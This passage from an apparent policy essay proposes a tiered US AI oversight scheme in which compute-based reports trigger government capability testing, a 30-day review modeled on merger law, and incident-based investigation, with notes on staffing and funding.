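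These safeguards would help, though a determined administration could still appoint compliant evaluators or drag out a review. But the lack of an AI licensing law did not prevent the June order, in which the government restricted two models, probably under a general export statute. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result that month as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The risk of political misuse is therefore a reason to limit officials' existing powers as well as to be careful about granting new ones.

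### Reports as a trigger for stronger duties

Heim and Koessler view compute as a first filter, which suggests a way to combine the tiers. A large training run would trigger a report, the report would lead to a test, and only a worrying test result would delay a release. Most companies would never get past the first step. LawAI, a legal research institute, also calls compute thresholds an excellent initial filter, and it calls evaluations of a model's abilities a particularly promising complement.

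A 1976 American statute works roughly this way for mergers. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but to stop the merger they generally have to go to court. The European Union's AI Act has a similar sequence for models. After a developer has given notice and evaluated its model, the European Commission can demand that the developer restrict or withdraw it.

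In the water-plant example, the company's notice in January would give CAISI five months to prepare a test of the model's hacking ability. In June, CAISI would run the test on a version without safeguards. The company could release the model on schedule if it scored low, but a high score would start a 30-day wait. During the wait, the software's makers could repair their products, and officials who still considered the release too dangerous could take their evidence to a judge.

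The 2023 reporting duty would have been a good first stage for such a system, since it covered plans, security and test results. But its value as a filter depended on a second stage, which did not exist. A report could still inform later policy or prompt a private conversation with the company, but neither reliably protects anyone from a particular model.

If reports triggered further requirements, companies would have even more reason to test less rigorously, so someone else would have to run the test that determines whether those requirements apply. The compute threshold would also miss efficient models that fall below it. Incidents could be a second trigger, since an episode like the attack on Hugging Face reveals a dangerous ability regardless of how much compute the model was trained with. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues for combining mandatory incident reports with a power to investigate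 serious cases and a defined government response.

Each of these stages needs staff. Without technical experts, a 30-day review could expire before anyone had finished testing the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* summarizes Obernolte and Trahan's earlier, broader draft, which would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for work that includes evaluating AI systems and licensing the verification organizations. The draft would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.
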